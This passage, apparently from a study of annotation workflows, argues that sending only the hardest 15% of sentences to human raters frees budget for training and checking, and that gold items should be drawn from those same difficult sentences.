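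Sending only difficult items to people works better as a complement to feedback. In this study, people needed to judge only 15% of the sentences, which would free most of the human budget for training and closer checking. The gold items should come from that same 15%, because raters would learn little about their remaining work by practicing on sentences the AI already handles well. Gold answers for these difficult sentences are also likely to be the most expensive to make.
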